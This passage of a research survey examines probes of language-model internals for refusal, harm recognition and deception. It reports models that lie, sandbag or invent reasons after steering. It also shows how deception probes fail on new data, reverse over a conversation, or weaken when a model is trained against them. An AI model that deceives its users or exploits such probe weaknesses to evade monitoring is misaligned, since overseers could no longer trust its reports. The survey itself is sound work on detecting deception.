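This only partly restored the refusal signal, and the rise may not reflect refusal. Token probabilities add up to 1, so making the letters less likely must make other tokens more likely. The random heads don't control for this, because ablating them did not make the letters less likely. The heads in question are also in the later layers, roughly 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the low refusal reading at layer 11, and something earlier must have kept it from rising.

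The results for Qwen3-8B were weaker. The letter instruction had a similar effect on its answers, but its cosines with the refusal direction were close to zero in both formats, and ablating the corresponding heads did not restore the refusal signal. The study didn't measure harm recognition in either model, so the letter instruction may have stopped the models from acting on harm they recognised, or it may have weakened the recognition. A harmfulness reading in both formats would help to distinguish the two.

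### When a persona prevents refusal

The persona a model adopts can have a similar effect. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction from contrasting instructions about how compliant to be. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction at layer 20 reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, 56.2% of the steered replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so the model had not simply become willing to help.

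Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction from the steered model at layer 20, and refusals returned to 96.8%. This is unsurprising, because they had just added the direction at that layer, so removing it mostly cancels the steering. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, because two more layers have processed the change by then. Refusals rose to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that layer left them at 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing the persona direction at layer 22 brought them back to 75.7%.

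They also added the refusal direction to the steered Llama model. Adding it at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. They conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal that it still computes.

If so, a refusal probe can be correct about an early layer and wrong about the reply. Steering at layer 20 can't change the activations in earlier layers at the last prompt token, so a probe on that token at layer 14 would give the same reading whether the model refused 97% of requests or 2%. Steering is artificial, but an early probe would also miss any natural influence that acts only in the late layers.

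### The same gap outside safety

Models can also represent the answer to a harmless question without giving it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models questions about cause and effect using prompts that contradict common sense, such as one describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a linear probe found the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, and the wrong answers often matched common sense instead of the prompt.

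Interventions in Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed evidence on whether the model used what the probe read. Removing the probe's direction nearly eliminated the difference between the model's outputs for a question and for the same question with cause and effect exchanged. But changing the reading along that direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation near the end of the network with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers. That replacement transfers everything in the activation, so it is weak evidence about the one direction.

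The answer format mattered here too. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.263 on the ordinary yes-or-no question, but 0.988 when it could choose between two labelled options for which event caused which. Multiple-choice options therefore revealed what the model had worked out, whereas in the WMDP study they hid the model's tendency to refuse. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original labels were partly confounded with the question format, and probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on others. The 96.9% figure therefore probably exaggerates how well the probe isolates the causal answer.

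### What each reading can support

To say that a model recognised harm, a researcher needs a probe reading that stays high for harmful requests the model answers and low for harmless requests it refuses. The best place to take this reading is at the end of the instruction. The claim is stronger if steering along the probe's direction changes the model's answer when it is asked about harm, and does so more than steering along random directions. The claim does not require the reading to affect refusal. The probe needs testing on several kinds of harm, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

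To say that a model was going to refuse, a researcher needs a reading that matches the model's response in those mismatched cases. A reading from the end of the prompt is better for this than one from the end of the instruction, and a late layer is safer than an early one. The reading also has to come from the prompt the model received, including its format and persona, because changing either can remove the refusal. Even then, it supports a prediction of the response more than a claim about what determined it, as the reworded requests showed. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found that, in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, the refusal direction with the best linear separation was causally brittle.

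Together, the two readings can help explain a mistaken refusal. Suppose a model refuses to help the novelist with the burglary scene. If both readings are high, the model has probably mistaken the scene for a real burglary plan, and training on more fiction might help it tell the difference. If only the refusal reading is high, the model probably refused without recognising any harm, perhaps because of a word or phrase that often appears in refused requests. A developer would need to find that trigger, since teaching the model that the scene is harmless would not correct the mistake.

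## Whether a reading keeps its meaning in new settings

A probe can read the wrong thing and still pass its test, because researchers usually draw the test cases from the same source as the training cases. Suppose a deception probe responds only to whether a reply mentions secrecy. If p is the share of deceptive replies that mention it, and n is the share of honest replies that do, then

AUROC = (1 + p − n) / 2

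With p at 95% and n at 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, both on the training cases and on new cases from the same source. In conversations about planning a surprise party, every reply might mention secrecy, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. In an office where honest staff discuss confidential files and dishonest staff discuss other things, p might be 10% and n 90%. The AUROC would be 0.1, far worse than guessing.

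Scores with an AUROC of 0.1 are as informative as scores with an AUROC of 0.9, because reversing them raises the AUROC to 0.9. But nobody would know to reverse them without labels from the office.

Testing a probe in a new setting can therefore show what it reads, provided that the possible explanations predict different results there. A probe for deception and a probe for secrecy would give opposite results in the office, but nearly the same results on the original source, however many cases the researcher collected from it.

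### Negated facts

The truth probes that failed on negated statements are an early example. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained them on statements about six subjects, such as animals and cities, using activations from a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject not included in their training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negations of those facts. They were small neural networks, so the failure isn't limited to linear probes.

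If negation had no effect on the probes' outputs, they would have given each negated statement the same label as the original and scored about 18%. Their actual score lies between that and guessing, so negation seems to have affected their outputs, but too little. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

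Later researchers dealt with this confound by using two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. This works for a confound someone has already identified, but it did not help with the next confound.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors carry over from one kind of lie to another. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four open-weight models under test. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies.

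*Beyond Liars' Bench* found the same reversal in a Mistral model. After each reply, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the prefilled answer "No", then probed the activations at the end. A probe trained on other kinds of lie scored 0.12, while one trained on half of this dataset scored 0.95 on the other half. The activations therefore contained information that separated the two groups, but the first probe ranked them backwards. The two-direction remedy for negation scored 0.15 when applied to the replies themselves.

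The wording of the replies probably explains much of this. In Llama's part of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies (90%) deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies (7%) do. A detector that simply flagged denials as lies would therefore have an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. One that classified denials as honest would score 0.084, close to the 0.12 of the benchmark's probe. The 0.95 is also less impressive because a probe trained on this dataset could do well just by detecting denials.

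Al Zami and colleagues show how such a probe can look successful. They had Llama play characters who hide what they know and characters who are honest about it, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The resulting direction flagged 88% of the lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but this hardly affected the score because honest denials made up less than 7% of the honest replies.

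To hold the wording fixed, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." There were 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The direction's AUROC fell to 0.71, which was no better than chance in this case, since random directions reached as high as 0.73. (The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so their activations differed for reasons that had nothing to do with lying.)

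Another direction did better. It came from contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identical replies, it scored 0.79 in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral, both above the range of random directions. It was slightly above that range in Qwen but not in Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. This is reasonable evidence that some models carry a readable signal of whether they know an answer they deny knowing, although the topics of the questions could explain part of the result.

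The probe's performance also depended heavily on the layer. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the benchmark's kind of probe, it scored 0.11 on these lies at layer 20 of Llama and 0.94 at layer 40. But even at layer 40, a threshold that produced false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies caught none of the 139 lies. The probe ranked most of the lies above the honest replies in the same dataset, but all of its scores were too low to reach that threshold.

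### Honest replies that sound like lies

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the two Apollo deception probes would raise alarms when nobody was deceiving anyone. They wrote prompts that lead the model to say something false, or to repeat someone else's lie, without misleading the user. In one, the user proposes a game of "wrong answers only", and the model says that the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines. In another, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and recites a student's made-up excuse about a grandmother's surgery. Every reply is honest by construction, so every alarm is a false positive:

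| Test | Probe trained on Instructed-Pairs | Probe trained on Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien | under 36% | under 36% |
| Paraphrasing a lie | under 36% | under 36% |
| Translating a lie into Spanish | under 36% | under 36% |

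The recited, paraphrased and translated lines all came from lies in the Roleplaying dataset. The probes nearly always fired when the model spoke such a line in character, and much less often when it reworked the line as a writing assistant or translator. So the content of a lie was not enough to make the probes fire. Playing a part seems to have mattered more, though paraphrasing and translating also change the words.

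The low rate for the alien may be due to true answers rather than to the probes giving low readings for ignorant characters. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country, whereas the peasant says that the human eye can see evil spirits. The peasant is the most revealing case because the two probes disagreed almost completely about it. Both are called "deception probes" and did well on the original tests, but they can't be measuring the same thing.

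The thresholds for these probes are known to be unstable, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrasts. The results cover only these two probes. The tests refute the claim that an alarm shows an intention to deceive, but under the weaker claim that the probes detect false statements, most of the alarms for sarcasm could count as correct.

A probe for falsehood would also miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

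### Training on text the model did not write

One suspected cause of these failures is that many deception probes are trained on text the model didn't write. In instruction pairs such as Apollo's, the researcher writes the factual statement and inserts it into the chat as if the model had said it.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of facts for 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive. But such probes can learn only the effects of the instruction. These effects may include an intention to deceive, or the model may only have registered that the prompt was about deception.

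The probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets. On one set, in which models contradict known facts under pressure, it scored 0.374. Instructions about lying under pressure raised that to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each test set gave an average of 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, which inflates the average. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721. Probes trained on the test sets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the low scores did not come from a lack of differences that a probe could read.

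Probes seem to work better when trained on text that the model wrote itself. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, labelled by whether they contradicted what the model believed. Its average AUROC on five *Liars' Bench* datasets was 0.100 higher than that of a probe trained on instruction pairs. They also cite a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues in which probes performed worse when trained on text the model did not generate. But the Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the two training sets also differed in their prompts and in what the labels meant.

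### The part of a probe that transfers

When a probe fails in a new setting, the model may lack a state common to both settings, or it may have one that the probe missed. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to distinguish these cases using principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones.

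They took the first 100 components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the Roleplaying dataset and looked for a small subset that would work in a new setting. They started with no components. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component, trained a probe on the role-play data using the enlarged subset, and kept the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new setting. They stopped when no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001, then scored the probe on examples they had not used in the search.

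| Probe | Insider trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the new setting | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search selected about 15 components for the first setting and 14 for the second. It selected only eight for a third, where the model is asked to confirm its insider trading, but the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 there. So the role-play data contained nearly everything needed for a probe that works elsewhere, but ordinary training had mixed it with information that doesn't carry over.

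Finding the right components still required labels from the new setting, because training on role-play favours any component that separates lies from honest replies in role-play. It may favour a component that carries a theatrical tone as much as one that carries something more general. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. On deliberate underperformance, even choosing the components that mattered most to a probe trained on that setting gave worse results than guessing, presumably because some components point in opposite directions in the two settings.

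Yoo and Skapars had some success without target labels. They gave a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked it to rate how well the contrast would generalise. The 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided search on insider trading, but only 25% on underperformance. They did not test whether Llama uses any of these components.

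Another shortcut has had mixed results. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) restricted probes to three components that describe how the activations of role-played characters differ. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets in the smaller Llama models it studied. But average transfer fell from 0.732 to 0.639 when Al Zami and colleagues tried the same restriction on the 70-billion-parameter model.

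### One direction for many kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also found that when a probe fails to transfer, a direction that works everywhere is not ruled out. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, worked well on others, such as logic, fiction and ethics, but were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on every kind did well on all of them.

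To predict which probes would transfer, they compared the weights w_A of a probe from one domain with the weights w_B of a probe from another, using the covariance Σ of the data in the new domain:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the new data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit isn't very surprising, since a probe should work in a new domain if its readings there match those of a probe trained on that domain. Calculating the correlation still requires labels, because one of the two probes has to be trained on the new domain.

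The success of joint training is also weaker evidence for a general state of "lying" than it looks. Suppose a model marks factual lies on coordinate x and sycophantic lies on coordinate y, and each coordinate stays at zero in the other kind of case. A probe that reads x + y will detect both kinds perfectly, even though nothing in the model represents what they have in common. A probe trained on factual lies alone would read only x and miss every sycophantic lie.

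Ying and colleagues consider an explanation like this for their steering results. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions and measured the odds it gave to the correct answer over a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised those odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are tiny, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions from factual domains. Still, the general direction, which was the best detector across settings, did not make the model more accurate.

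### Perfect transfer from a shared template

A probe can score perfectly in a new setting because that setting repeats a confound from the training data. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a linear probe on lies about geography in a small Qwen model and tested it on lies about science and history. The AUROC was 1.000 for these and all other pairings of the three subjects. But every lie followed a prompt that began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected only the game invitation would also have scored 1.000.

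These tests changed the subject but kept the template, so they could show only that the probe wasn't reading geography. Nyoma therefore added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game, and trained the probe on one format and tested it on the other. To compare models with different activation spaces, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 when the family changed as well. These scores are lower than the perfect ones, but they are much better evidence that lies have something in common.

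Prompt length could explain some of the transfer between models, since the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding, so it's unclear whether the original result depended on length or the padding created a new problem.

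Even a probe that transferred for the right reason might read something the model doesn't use. Nyoma steered Qwen along the mean difference between lying and honest activations on eight questions, and none of the replies was a plausible false answer. The correct answer disappeared every time, which at first looked like lying, but the replies were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Steering in the opposite direction never made a lying model tell the truth. The direction might still be part of how the model lies, since a mean difference can steer badly for other reasons, but its success at detecting lies in several settings isn't evidence that it is.

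### When training changes the model

A new setting can also be a new version of the model. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the earlier versions of two Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Cooney and colleagues found a sharper drop for lies that researchers had trained into a model. The detectors that did poorly on those models, including the Apollo probe, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original model was prompted to lie. To test whether the type of lie caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to keep a user's gender secret, as one group of the trained models did. Their own probe worked well on the prompted version but failed on the trained one, so fine-tuning itself seems to have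 caused the drop. Training a model against a probe can also weaken the reading while the behaviour remains.

### Changes over a conversation

A reading can reverse without any change to the model's weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each answer already filled in, and trained a probe at the answer token to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question q, they compared the probe's score φ for the factual answer a⁺ with its score for the non-factual answer a⁻, then added up the differences:

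margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means that the probe mostly ranks the factual answers higher, and a negative one means that it ranks them lower.

In a first test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. The margin turned negative within a few exchanges. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) studied such reversals in models told to give false verdicts on statements. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, it found that probes followed the instructed output instead of the truth. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their own probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on a mix of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, where it had to identify the factual answer in both.

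The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The margin for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same.

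Most of these conversations came from other sources, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma. A conversation that Gemma wrote itself had a similar effect. Science fiction stories on related themes had much less effect, and the smallest Gemma model hardly changed. The study covers only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, so it shows that such reversals can happen but doesn't measure how common they are. Kramár and colleagues point out that language models struggle with long inputs and conversations of many turns, so it is not surprising that probes on their activations do too.

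### Whether the model's state changed or the probe's meaning did

The reversal has at least three possible explanations. The model's estimate of the facts may have changed, and the probe may have read the new estimate correctly. The direction may now carry different information. Or the probe may always have read something like "what the speaker in this conversation would claim" rather than factuality, which matches the facts when the speaker is an ordinary assistant.

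The stable readings for general questions are evidence against a wholesale change in what the direction represents, since it still sorted those answers correctly. They do not rule out the speaker explanation, because someone who claims to be a god may well agree that sound can't travel through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues favour an account based on role-play. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which an estimate of the facts should not do.

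Gemma's own answers changed along with the readings:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, after the chakra conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The probe therefore failed to track the facts, though it still predicted Gemma's answers at least roughly. Anyone using it as a lie detector would have been badly misled, because it would have classified the false claims about chakras as true.

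Two experiments could help separate the explanations. A researcher could train a new probe inside the conversation, on questions about its topic with known answers. If a different direction sorted those answers correctly, the model would still have the facts in a form that the original probe no longer reads. The researcher could also set a task that depends on the facts without asking the model to state them in character, as Cooney and colleagues did when they used a French translation to reveal a belief about the user's gender. For the chakra conversation, the researcher might ask for the answer key to an anatomy exam. An answer key that matched standard anatomy would suggest that the model had changed its role but not its estimate.

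Another test is to end the role. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies, and the model criticised them. The readings on chakras moved a long way back towards the facts, though the margin didn't become positive. This fits the speaker explanation fairly well, but a model that had changed its estimate might also change it back after reading a correction.

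Steering can show whether later layers still respond to a direction in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction at the token before the answer made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. It had much the same effect after the conversation about consciousness, but made "no" more likely after the one about chakras. Both the direction and the token differed from the factuality probe's, so this result can't settle what the probe was reading. It does show that a steering test at the start of a conversation can mislead us about the same direction's effect later on.

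## When a reasoning model's decision can first be read

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it acts. In some recent studies, a probe on the pre-generation activation, taken before the model had written anything, accurately predicted the action. This suggests that the model decides first and then writes reasons for its decision. Other studies place the decision later, between the first sentence of the reasoning and its end.

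### What the prompt can settle

When a model acts differently across runs of the same prompt, its activation before generation can show at most a disposition, as with the copyright request that a model sometimes refused. If a model calls a search tool in 14 of 20 runs and answers from memory in the other six, a probe applied before the reasoning can read at most a 70% chance of a search.

This puts a ceiling on a probe's AUROC. Suppose that half of the test prompts lead to a tool call with probability p, which is more than one half, and the rest with probability 1 − p. The best possible probe separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Now compare a random run that ended in a tool call with a random run that did not. With probability p², the first run came from a tool-prone prompt and the second did not, so the probe ranks them correctly. With probability 2p(1 − p), both came from the same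 kind of prompt, and the tie counts as half. Therefore

AUROC = p² + p(1 − p) = p

Even a perfect reading of a 70% disposition would score only 0.7. If a probe scores 0.95 before the reasoning, the model's dispositions must be strong, because in this example no probe could score that high if they were below 95%.

Researchers can test whether a probe reads the model's disposition to call a tool by running each prompt many times. If it does, a prompt with a reading of 70% should lead to a call in about 70% of its runs. If the probe reads only a cue that accompanies tool calls, some prompts with that reading might always lead to a call and others never. Running each prompt only once can't distinguish these cases, because the average across prompts is 70% in both.

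A strong disposition doesn't necessarily mean that the model has already decided. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 correctly with a few lines of working will answer 408 every time, although it may not have computed 408 by the end of the prompt. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that a model could likewise decide whether to refuse during its reasoning and still reach the same outcome in every run. So if the outcome varies between runs, something after the prompt must have settled it, but a constant outcome doesn't show that the model decided before reasoning.

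### Predicting tool calls before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained logistic probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. They used two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which the model receives a request and descriptions of any available tools. They trained separate probes at nine positions, from the end of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning.

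Before the reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth. The AUROC fell at about the 5% point of the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases.

The dip probably occurs because the activation at a token early in the reasoning, which may be any word in the middle of a sentence, holds less of the relevant information in linear form. The model can still retrieve that information from the prompt through attention. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest instead that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. But the first few sentences of reasoning can't make the outcome harder to predict in principle, because someone who could predict it from the prompt could ignore them.

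They then steered with the mean difference between the pre-generation activations for the two choices. At the strongest setting, the flip rates varied widely:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls caused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Adding a direction for a different decision, true or false in a set of logic problems, flipped no choices. This is good evidence that the tool direction affects tool calls and that the flips didn't come merely from disturbing the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the state before the reasoning determines the choice. Although the direction came from pre-generation activations, the researchers kept adding it while the model reasoned and chose its action, so the effect may have come from any of those later tokens.

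One comparison suggests that Qwen did much of its deciding while reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the same steering flipped only 18% to 29% of choices. If Qwen had settled the choice before reasoning, the reasoning should not have made the choice easier to change. Steering probably worked partly by changing what Qwen wrote as it reasoned. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool set the volume. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

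Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation. Two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering caused in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen had invented facts or intentions to support the call. An invented reason can still help cause the call, because once the model has written "maybe they want the volume up", it processes that text like any other when it acts.

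The cases that flipped were probably closer calls before steering. In all eight comparisons, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on average for the cases that flipped than for those that didn't, although in one the difference was tiny. When Qwen was steered toward tool calls on When2Call, the averages were 420 tokens for the cases that flipped and 158 for the rest. If longer reasoning indicates a closer call, the model's decisions should vary more across repeated unsteered runs in the cases that flipped.

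### How much the request explains

A probe could predict most of these tool calls by detecting whether any tool suits the request. About 57% of the When2Call examples call for a tool. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information, or explain that the tools can't help. The second benchmark combines simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that match none of the tools. If a suitable tool were available in 95% of the cases where the model called a tool and 5% of the cases where it didn't, a probe that detected only suitability would have an AUROC of 0.95. For "Baby Shark", the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, which it could have done just by detecting that a volume control doesn't play songs.

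The model may well base its choice on whether there is a suitable tool. But a probe that detects whether the model has recognized a suitable tool may be reading a step that comes before the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues report neither a text-only baseline nor repeated runs of the same prompt, so their results don't distinguish recognizing a suitable tool from deciding to use it. A harder test would use only requests for which a suitable tool exists but the model sometimes answers without it, such as sums it might do without a calculator. A probe that detected only suitability couldn't predict the model's choice on those requests.

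### Answers before the working

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer to a yes-or-no question could be predicted before the model wrote its reasoning. They mostly used ordinary chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, with a prompt that ended "Let's think step by step:". They computed a mean-difference direction at the final colon and used it to predict the answer. The order of the options varied at random, so the probe had to predict "yes" or "no" rather than a letter.

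| Task | Change in accuracy from written reasoning (percentage points) | AUROC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | −10.4 to +11.8 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | +7.4 to +11.2 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0.69–0.88 |

On anachronisms, the probe predicted Qwen 2.5 3B's answers better than the correct answers would have. The model was right only 78.8% of the time, so a perfect detector of real anachronisms would have predicted its answers with an AUROC of about 0.8 (assuming that few of the errors were unreadable replies), while the probe scored 0.996. The probe must have picked up either what the model classifies as an anachronism or some feature of the wording that leads it to answer wrongly. Because Cox and colleagues sampled the answers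 at a temperature of 0.7, the score also shows that the prompt almost completely determined the answers.

Cox and colleagues attribute the lower scores on logical deduction to the model working out the answer as it writes. This explanation fits the averages, since reasoning helped most on this task, but not the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, 0.88, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.69. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, so it may often have been guessing, and no probe can predict a guess that depends on tokens the model hasn't sampled yet. Repeated runs would also help here, because answers that vary between runs weren't determined by the prompt. If the model always gives the same answer to a problem but the probe can't predict it, the model probably works the answer out during the reasoning.

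A model does not always keep an answer that a probe can read early. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion is guaranteed. Cox and colleagues tested for this by replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, even though the early probe reading was almost perfect on that task.

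Steering flipped answers more often than steering along random directions of the same length did, and it often led the models to invent premises. One model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were right but the conclusion didn't follow. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (2026) reports similar inventions after steering along a direction that tracks whether an answer option is correct. It also reports less post-hoc reasoning on step-by-step mathematics.

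Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes show steering can change the answer without going through the reasoning. But they steered every token after the prompt, including those of the answer, so the steering may have directly favoured one answer at the end. They acknowledge this, and suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer. They also argue that a model that can invent suitable premises must still be reasoning well, but only a minority of the flips fit that description. A judge model classified 200 randomly chosen flips and found that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

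In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before it answers, the readings were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write. The steering result is hard to interpret because GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments, saying this design needs a different technique. But they did probe it, and could predict its tool calls before it began reasoning. So how early a choice can be read seems to depend on the choice as well as the model.

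To see what their probes had read, Cox and colleagues converted each probe's direction into the words it made most likely. Many were junk, but others included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for bad behaviour. The researchers conclude that the probes find concepts such as "implausible" that imply an answer in context, and that the models probably have no dedicated feature for the answer itself. This distinction hardly matters for a question about plausibility, because judging a sentence implausible is most of what it takes to answer "no". It matters more for actions, because a model can judge a request harmful and help anyway, as the separate harmfulness and refusal readings at nearby prompt tokens showed.

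### Choices that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent compared their probe with a text-only baseline, which the tool study did not do. The probe predicted whether Qwen3-8B would speak or stay silent. It hardly beat the baseline before the reasoning began, and stayed close to it until near the end, when it improved sharply. The kind of gap in the conversation was readable from the start, so the model seems to have recognised the situation before it decided what to do, near the end of its reasoning.

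A late reading may just recover what the model has already written, so Mendi and Bent also tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. Without any reasoning, this model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and any disruption made it more likely to speak. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought its decisions closer to the originals than filler did, so the content of the reasoning had some influence, which Mendi and Bent describe as modest.

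The tasks may partly explain the difference from the tool study. A list of tools usually makes it obvious whether one of them suits a request, whereas deciding when to interrupt a conversation takes judgement. But the difficulty of the task can't be the only reason for the late decision, because training also affects when a model chooses. When the researchers trained the same model to choose immediately, a probe at the prompt could read its choice almost perfectly.

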